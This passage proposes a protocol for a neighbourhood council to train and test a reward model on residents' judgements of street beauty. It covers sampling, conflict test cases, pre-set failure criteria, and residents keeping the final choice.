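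A code could therefore set firm limits that anyone can check, and a model trained on residents' judgements could help to choose among the designs that meet them. This limits the damage from a bad model, which could recommend the duller of two acceptable designs but could not approve one that breaks the rules.

### A protocol for one neighbourhood

Suppose a council wants to rebuild the main street of a neighbourhood of 6,000 people, and its architects have more ideas than residents have time to judge. A reward model could help choose a shortlist. The numbers below are a starting point, not an established standard.

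1. **Whom to ask.** Invite 150 residents by lottery, with enough renters, older people, disabled people and shop workers to examine each group separately. Ask 50 people from elsewhere in the city to judge the test pairs too. Keep their answers out of the training data and use them to see whether residents really have a different taste.
2. **What to show.** Take new photographs at eye level, including footpaths and courtyards that cars cannot reach. Show many places in both summer and winter, and both busy and empty. Ask which place is more beautiful and, separately, where people would rather spend time. Let them answer "equal" or "I can't tell from a picture".
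3. **How to divide the work.** If each resident judges 50 pairs, the council gets 7,500 judgements. Use 5,000 of them on different pairs for training, and the other 2,500 to have ten people judge each of 250 test pairs. Repeat a few pairs a week later to see how often people change their minds.
4. **How to train.** Start with an existing street model and train it further on the 5,000 local comparisons. Nobody has established how many a neighbourhood needs, so check whether accuracy is still rising when the last thousand go in.
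5. **What to check on foot.** Ask a separate group of residents to mark 20 places they love and 20 they dislike, and to explain why. Photograph all 40 and have the model score them.

At least 100 of the test pairs should be conflict cases. A small pilot group can suggest candidates, and the ten judges can confirm which ones go against the feature. The table gives examples.

| Feature the model may rely on | Place residents might prefer | Place the feature favours |
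|---|---|---|
| Greenery | A well-kept stone square | An overgrown road verge |
| Empty roads | A handsome street full of parked cars | A plain street without any |
| Signs of wealth | A cared-for row of modest houses | An expensive but blank apartment block |
| Looking safe | A crooked old lane | A wide, brightly lit road |
| Good weather | A fine street in drizzle | A dull street in sunshine |
| Glossy drawings | A good design in a rough sketch | A weak design in a polished image |

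The council should publish its reasons for stopping before it sees any results. It would be enough for the model to fail on any one of these:

- It agrees with residents on fewer than 60 of 100 conflict cases. A model that guessed would reach 60 only about 3% of the time.
- A simple count of green pixels predicts residents' choices on the ordinary test pairs about as well as the model does.
- It predicts one group's choices at least ten percentage points less accurately than everyone else's, and that group does not disagree more among itself.
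- It puts fewer than 28 of the 40 marked places on the correct side of the neighbourhood's median score.
- Residents like the designs it rejected as much as the ones it shortlisted.

The last check requires the council to show residents some rejected designs, drawn in the same style and weather as the shortlisted ones. If most answers are "equal" or "I can't tell", the pictures don't give people enough information to compare the designs, and the council should take them to see similar streets instead.

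A council can use a model that passes to help decide which designs to show residents first, but the residents and the council should still choose the design. After the street has been through a winter, the council should ask the same people whether they still like it. If they have come to dislike what the model scored highly, the council should not use that model on the next street.
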